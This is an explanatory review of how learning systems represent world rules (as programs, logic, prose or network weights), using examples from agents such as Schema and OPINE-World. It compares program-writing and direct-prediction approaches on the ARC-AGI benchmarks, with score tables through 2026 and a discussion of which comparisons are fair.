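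Performance fell when Six and colleagues withheld information about what the environment was, so some of the efficiency came from what the language model already knew. A few examples can also leave an important detail open. In a block-stacking task, the demonstrations didn't settle what happens when the gripper reaches the edge of the row, and the learned programs often got it wrong. The method did poorly in preliminary tests on balancing a pole on a moving cart. Some programs had sensible equations, so the difficulty seemed to be fitting the numbers in them.

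*VisualPatchWorld* (2026) separates these two jobs. A language model uses recorded events to propose several possible laws of motion as code. Each law can have up to 12 constants, and the language model supplies only their starting values.

### Chairs and bridges

Game rules are unusually easy to write down because a programmer has already written them. Many everyday concepts have no explicit definition. A chair usually has four legs, a seat and a back, but an office chair may stand on a single post and a beanbag has no legs. People recognise faces in bad light, in cartoons and even on the fronts of cars, but they cannot state the rule they use.

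In *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, Melanie Mitchell notes that people easily understand an ant bridge, the bridge of a song or bridging the gender gap, and can imagine using one leg to make a bridge from a couch to a coffee table. To describe the concept formally, someone has to choose whether to treat a bridge as an object, a property of the Golden Gate, or a relation between that structure and the places on either side. When Joe Biden called himself a bridge to a new generation of leaders, the relation had only two parts instead of three, so a method that matches formal structures would miss the analogy.

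One reply is that a program doesn't have to be a definition. A probabilistic program can generate many variations of a concept and assign them different probabilities, as Bayesian Program Learning does for handwritten characters. That works well because people make characters with a few pen strokes, but no equally simple process produces everything people call a chair.

Another reply is that the program can be as long as necessary, so even a face-recognition network counts as one. But nobody can read the network's weights as a set of rules, and training it usually takes many examples. Programs in this broad sense can express such concepts, but they lose the other advantages. Language models now understand phrases like "bridging the gender gap" easily, which suggests that weights suit this kind of knowledge better than explicit definitions do.

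### Programs, logic, prose and weights

In the software agent *Schema*, a language model writes and revises a program that describes an unfamiliar environment. One environment, MazeBench, has 256 connected rooms, some with ice on the floor. A player who steps onto ice slides until something blocks the way or the ice ends. The agent learned this rule after about 2,600 actions. About 25,000 actions later, it used the rule to find a 38-step route through a new ice maze, and the program predicted every step correctly.

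The table shows how four kinds of representation could hold this rule.

| Form | The ice rule | Makes it easy to | Makes it hard to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | `while on_ice(p) and free(next(p, d)): p = next(p, d)` | calculate exactly where a slide ends | leave a detail undecided |
| Logic | If the player is sliding on ice and the next square is free, the player moves there. | reason in both directions, such as from the end of a slide to its possible starts | handle uncertain or ambiguous facts |
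| Natural language | "You keep sliding on ice." | record a rough or unfinished idea | calculate a long route |
| Network weights | Many numbers that may also affect other predictions | learn from noisy images and sounds | find, check or change one rule |

The boundaries between these forms aren't strict. The logic programs that Popper learns are both logic and code, for example, and programmers put comments in natural language next to their code.

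*Schema* compared code with prose by having a version of its agent describe its discoveries in ordinary notes. After about 20,000 actions in MazeBench, the notes had 6,133 lines and the program had 2,012. On ten hard games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games without instructions, the agent's efficiency score was 72.9% with code and 58.8% with notes. An agent that wrote code but had no tool for planning with it scored 59.2%. Code may therefore help in these games mainly because a computer can search it for a plan, rather than because it records the rules more accurately.

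Written notes can still supplement code. OPINE-World keeps a Python program, written notes, and a table of how often each type of object has reacted to each action. The notes record rejected explanations and open questions, which a program that makes a single prediction can't represent. On five games, Courtis and colleagues found that the system needed more actions and more rounds of rewriting per level without the notes. Comments in the code made up for part of the loss.

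The table of reactions represents uncertainty. The games are deterministic, so if the same action on the same type of object has different results, the program must be missing a distinction, and the agent should investigate. Without the table, the system's score fell from 78.4% to 58.2%. It still modelled nearly all the effects it had seen, but in the nine games that Courtis and colleagues examined, it discovered only about half as many effects as it did with the table.

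### Programs with neural parts

Since no single form suits every kind of knowledge, Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend programs that can call neural networks. For example, a program that checks whether a room has enough seats could use a network to find the chairs in a photograph, then count them and compare the total with the number of guests. The network recognizes chairs, which are hard to define, while the counting and comparison remain explicit in the program. DeepProbLog similarly combined a network that reads digits with a rule for addition.

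Segler (2019), in *World Programs for Model-Based Learning and Planning*, describes a larger example from chemistry, a system that plans how to make a molecule from simpler ones. A symbolic procedure compared the molecules before and after recorded reactions and removed the parts that didn't change, which left about 300,000 rules for rewriting molecules. Neural networks then learned which rules are likely to apply to a given molecule and whether a proposed reaction would work.

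The system searches backwards from the target molecule until it reaches available ingredients. It found plans for 95% of 497 molecules, compared with 56% for a search guided by a hand-written heuristic. In a blind test, 45 chemists chose the system's plans over published ones 57% of the time, which Segler takes to mean that they considered the two equally good. The rules are explicit, so a chemist can check each step of a plan, but the reasons for choosing that step are hidden in the networks.

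A neural network can also turn a program's output into images. In *Code World Model* (2026), a software agent writes code that tracks what happens in a virtual world, and a video network turns the current state into realistic pictures. The code can keep the world consistent without specifying the colour of every pixel.

These hybrids still need a suitable connection between their neural and symbolic parts. In PoE-World, for example, a language model writes the rules, but a separate tool has to turn each video frame into a list of objects. The tool was unreliable, so Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to adapt it by hand for each game, and they tested only two games and their variations.

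## Writing a program or predicting the answer directly

PoE-World and WorldCoder always write code, so their results can't show whether a learner needs to write code. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of coloured-grid puzzles, is a better test because a learner can either write a program for a puzzle (induction) or predict the answer grid directly (transduction).

### A puzzle and its program

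An ARC puzzle typically has two to five example pairs of input and output grids, plus a new input grid for which the solver must produce the output. Grids have up to 30 squares on each side, and each square is one of ten colours. Every square of the answer must be right.

In one puzzle for which Li and colleagues wrote a program, a blue vertical bar separates two equally large areas of maroon and black squares. The output is the size of one area. It has a teal square wherever both areas are black, and black squares everywhere else. If a row has maroon, black, black to the left of the bar and black, black, maroon to the right, its output is black, teal, black. A short Python function is enough:

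```python
def solve(grid):
    bar = grid[0].index("blue")
    return [["teal" if row[i] == row[bar + 1 + i] == "black" else "black"
             for i in range(bar)] for row in grid]
```

The second line finds the bar, and the rest compares each square on the left with its partner on the right.

François Chollet introduced ARC in 2019 in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which treats intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns new skills. Practice on one puzzle therefore shouldn't reveal how to solve the next, so the test puzzles don't appear in the training set. Deep learning at the time usually needed many examples of a task, and Chollet saw no existing machine learning method that could learn from the few examples in each ARC puzzle. He suggested a program synthesis system instead, which would search for programs that reproduce the examples. The programs would be written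 in a language with built-in knowledge of concepts such as objects, counting and symmetry.

The early results fitted this view. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), a report on the annual ARC contest, methods that predict the grid directly scored nothing until late 2023. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, reports that most AI approaches scored below 20% until 2024.

### Two networks with the same training

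Li and colleagues trained one network for each method and kept almost everything else the same. Both networks started as copies of Llama3.1-8B-instruct, a small open language model that had already learned from source code. ARC has too few puzzles to train such a network, so the team made more:

1. They solved 100 of ARC's training puzzles themselves. For each one they wrote a description in English, a Python function that solves it, and another function that generates random inputs.
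2. A language model recombined the descriptions into new ones and wrote both functions for each.
3. Running the functions produced the input and output grids.

This gave 100,000 new puzzles. One network learned to predict the program from the examples. The other learned to predict the output grid from the same examples and a test input.

After training on 100,000 puzzles, the program writer produced 2,048 programs for each new puzzle, and the system discarded any that failed on the examples. In a later run with 200,000 training puzzles, it produced 10,000 programs per puzzle and took a majority vote among those that fitted the examples. The direct predictor filled in its answer one square at a time, keeping the 20 most probable partial grids at each step. A combined system tried the programs first and used the direct prediction only if no program fitted the examples. Each system had two tries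 at each of 400 puzzles that neither network had trained on.

| Training puzzles | Program writer | Direct predictor | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000, with descriptions by GPT-4o-mini | 11.1% | 13.5% | 19.5% |
| 100,000, with descriptions by GPT-4 | 18.8% | 15.3% | 26.5% |
| 200,000, with descriptions by GPT-4 | 30.5% | 19.3% | 37.5% |

In the top row, the program writer solved about 44 puzzles, the direct predictor 54 and the combined system 78. The two networks' totals add up to 98, 20 more than the combined system solved, so they solved at most about 20 of the same puzzles. Each network missed most of the puzzles the other solved.

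Two networks can also differ by chance, so Li and colleagues trained many program-writing and many direct-prediction networks from different random starting points. Networks of the same kind tended to solve the same puzzles, but which puzzles they solved differed between the two kinds. Programs did better on puzzles that need precise calculation or combine several ideas, and direct prediction did better on fuzzier, perceptual ones. For instance, a Python program can count squares exactly, but it's hard to write one that decides whether a ragged shape looks like a damaged rectangle.

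These results conflict with the RobustFill study, in which the network that wrote programs solved far more spreadsheet tasks than the one that predicted outputs directly. They also conflict with the approach of the leading ARC team at the time, which favoured direct prediction.

The combined system relies on testing programs on the examples, but about 9% of the programs that fitted the examples still gave a wrong answer for the new input. A majority vote among the fitting programs would have removed about half of these errors. The 9% is still a much smaller share than o3-mini's on CodeARC.

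The direct predictor also depended on programs, because it learned from grids that Python code had generated. Li and colleagues therefore describe it as a network that learns to imitate code. Its success shows that a learner can answer a puzzle without a program, but not that it could have been trained without programs.

### Training on the puzzle itself

A direct predictor can make more use of a new puzzle's examples through test-time training, which trains the network further on that puzzle before it answers. A common method is to hide one example's output and train the network to predict it from the others, then repeat this with rotated and recoloured copies. With 200,000 training puzzles, test-time training raised the direct predictor's score from 19.3% to 29.8%, close to the program writer's 30.5%. The combined score rose to 43.3%. By the same subtraction as before, both networks could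 have solved up to 68 of the same puzzles, out of about 120 each, so they may overlap more as they improve.

In Li and colleagues' conference paper, the combined system scored 54.4% after training on 400,000 puzzles from several sources, and an updated version scored higher. The average person scores 60.2% on these puzzles, and the best people score 98%. In the 2024 contest, the best entries using only programs and the best using only direct prediction each scored around 40%, while all the top entries used both.

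Researchers then tried to use less human help or much smaller networks. SOAR, by Julien Pourcel and colleagues, has a language model write and revise programs in an evolutionary search, then trains the model on the record of that search, much as DreamCoder learns from its own solutions. It needs neither a hand-designed DSL nor a collection of solved puzzles. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the contest, credits it with scoring up to 52% on the original ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1.

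Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model predicts the answer directly instead of writing a program. It has about 7 million weights, roughly a thousandth as many as the networks that Li and colleagues trained. It keeps a draft answer and a separate working state, and improves both by running the same network repeatedly.

*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) describes CompressARC, which doesn't learn from other puzzles. For each puzzle, it trains a new network from random weights to find a short description of the puzzle's grids, and the trained network also produces the missing grid. Any general knowledge of grids must therefore come from the network's design. CompressARC uses description length much as Solomonoff's theory does, but its descriptions consist of a network's weights and inputs rather than code.

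In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small Transformer from scratch on the ARC puzzles, including the examples from the test puzzles but not the test answers. The run took an hour and a half on one graphics card.

Most of these systems did far worse on ARC-AGI-2, which came out in March 2025 with the same format but harder puzzles that combine more rules.

| System | Writes a program? | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Reported cost |
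|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOAR | yes | up to 52% | – | – |
| Tiny Recursive Model | no | about 45% | about 8% | – |
| CompressARC | no | 20–34% | about 4% | – |
| Vakde's Transformer | no | 44% | 7% | $0.67 for the whole run |
| NVARC, winner of the 2025 contest | no | – | 24% | $0.20 per puzzle |
| AlexNot | yes | – | 13% | $0.000035 per puzzle |

The scores come from different sets of test puzzles, some public and some secret, so small differences mean little.

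AlexNot, which has no neural network, uses hand-written pattern detectors to guide its search for the programs that best compress a puzzle (Case and Danger, *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, 2026). It reached about half of NVARC's score at less than a five-thousandth of the cost. Combined with NVARC, which Case and Danger call purely neural, it scored 31.5% on the contest's leaderboard. This suggests the two methods still solved different puzzles, as in the experiment by Li and colleagues.

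### The scores at the end of 2026

Scores rose sharply within a year. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won that year's ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25% on the secret puzzles and three other teams also passed 85%. A model with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, above the previous year's winning score.

One of the strongest entries, described by Frieder (2026) in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, uses several copies of an open language model to write and test transformation programs separately. Another step inspects their solutions and may revise the grids directly, so the final answer doesn't have to be the exact output of a program. The system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard within 12 hours on four graphics processors. Frieder attributes the score to many design and training choices together,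 so it can't be credited to the programs alone.

General language models from the large companies, which run without the contest's hardware limits, score even higher. The first two columns below come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which go up to 20 November 2026.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, provider's setup | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |
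| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% | 49.8% |

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the fixed puzzles with small games in March 2026. The player gets no instructions, has to discover the rules and the goal by acting, and scores higher for taking fewer actions. Research & Development World reports that the best model at first scored 0.50%. Skill at the fixed puzzles doesn't guarantee skill at the games. Inkling 2 Small, a smaller model, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

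*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the games, warns that even carefully made sets of fixed puzzles can be overfitted as developers create training data aimed at them. Near-perfect scores on the first two versions may therefore overstate how well the models handle new kinds of rules. This concern applies less to the ARC-AGI-3 games, which their designers chose to differ from what a model is likely to have seen.

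### Rules in hidden reasoning

A model that takes ARC-AGI-2 only has to return a grid, so the score doesn't show how it found the answer. It may have recognised the pattern at once, or it may have written out a rule in its private reasoning, applied it to each example, noticed a mistake and tried another rule. In the second case it did what an inductive learner does, except that it applied the rule itself instead of having an interpreter run it.

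Some of this reasoning is visible in the games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 invented a compact notation for its notes. One plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which lists changes to two coloured mechanisms in order. ARC Prize calls this an algebraic shorthand, not a full programming language. No computer ran the plan, so the model had to follow it correctly itself.

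In a separate test where GPT-6 Astra could run code, it wrote programs for each game. In a maze with guards, it began with a file for finding routes, then added files for combat and for moving patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what it saw. The same model can therefore represent a rule as private reasoning, shorthand or working code, depending on its tools.

GPT-6 Astra's score without those tools is strong evidence that a learner doesn't need to run code. It reached 99.9% on the secret games in the provider's setup, which carries the model's reasoning over from one move to the next. At the highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. But ARC Prize can't see the preserved reasoning, so the result doesn't settle whether the model could have succeeded without any explicit rules.

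The small networks are better evidence on that point because they have no text in which to state a rule. The Tiny Recursive Model and Vakde's Transformer solved over 40% of ARC-AGI-1, so many of its puzzles can be solved without stating a rule. They scored 7% to 8% on ARC-AGI-2, so it is unclear whether the same is true of puzzles that combine several rules. The networks might also have learned the steps of a program in their weights, and we can't tell from their scores whether they did.

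### Which comparisons are fair?

A comparison of the two methods should hold the training data and the computing constant, and few do.

| Comparison | Training | Computing used to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, first 100,000 puzzles | same starting network and puzzles | different: 2,048 programs, or a search that keeps 20 partial grids |
| Li and colleagues, 400,000 puzzles | 100,000 extra examples for the direct predictor | different, with test-time training for the direct predictor only |
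| Entries in the same year's contest | different | same limit |
| General models on the leaderboard | different and mostly secret | different |
| GPT-6 Astra in two setups | same model | about $26,000 in the standard setup, $19,000 in the provider's |

The experiment with 100,000 puzzles is the best controlled, and it gives stronger evidence about which puzzles suit each method than about which method is stronger. Sampling more programs kept improving the program writer's score, so a different sampling budget could have changed which network scored higher. The ranking also depended on the training data. When GPT-4 wrote the descriptions, the program writer gained almost 8 percentage points and the direct predictor gained less than 2, which reversed their order.

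The contest limits computing but lets teams use any training data and any open model. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* gives the limit as $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. The limit makes costs easier to compare, but a team whose system writes programs may also have a better language model than a team whose system predicts answers directly.

The two setups for GPT-6 Astra show that other factors can greatly affect a score. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, and its best score was 62.7%, about 37 points lower than in the provider's setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 also scored higher when the setup kept its reasoning and condensed long conversations. An agent that writes code also stores what it has learned in files, so part of its advantage over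 an agent without code may come from better memory.

The same problem affects the programs submitted to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. One system, Tycho, can have a helper build a working model of the game in code and test it before using it to plan. It scored 100% on the public games for $2,986, much less than GPT-6 Astra's runs cost, but Astra's runs were on different games and Tycho's developers reported its score themselves. *Schema*'s comparison of code with written notes is closer to a fair test on ARC-AGI-3, and the advantage of code in that comparison came mostly from the planning tool.
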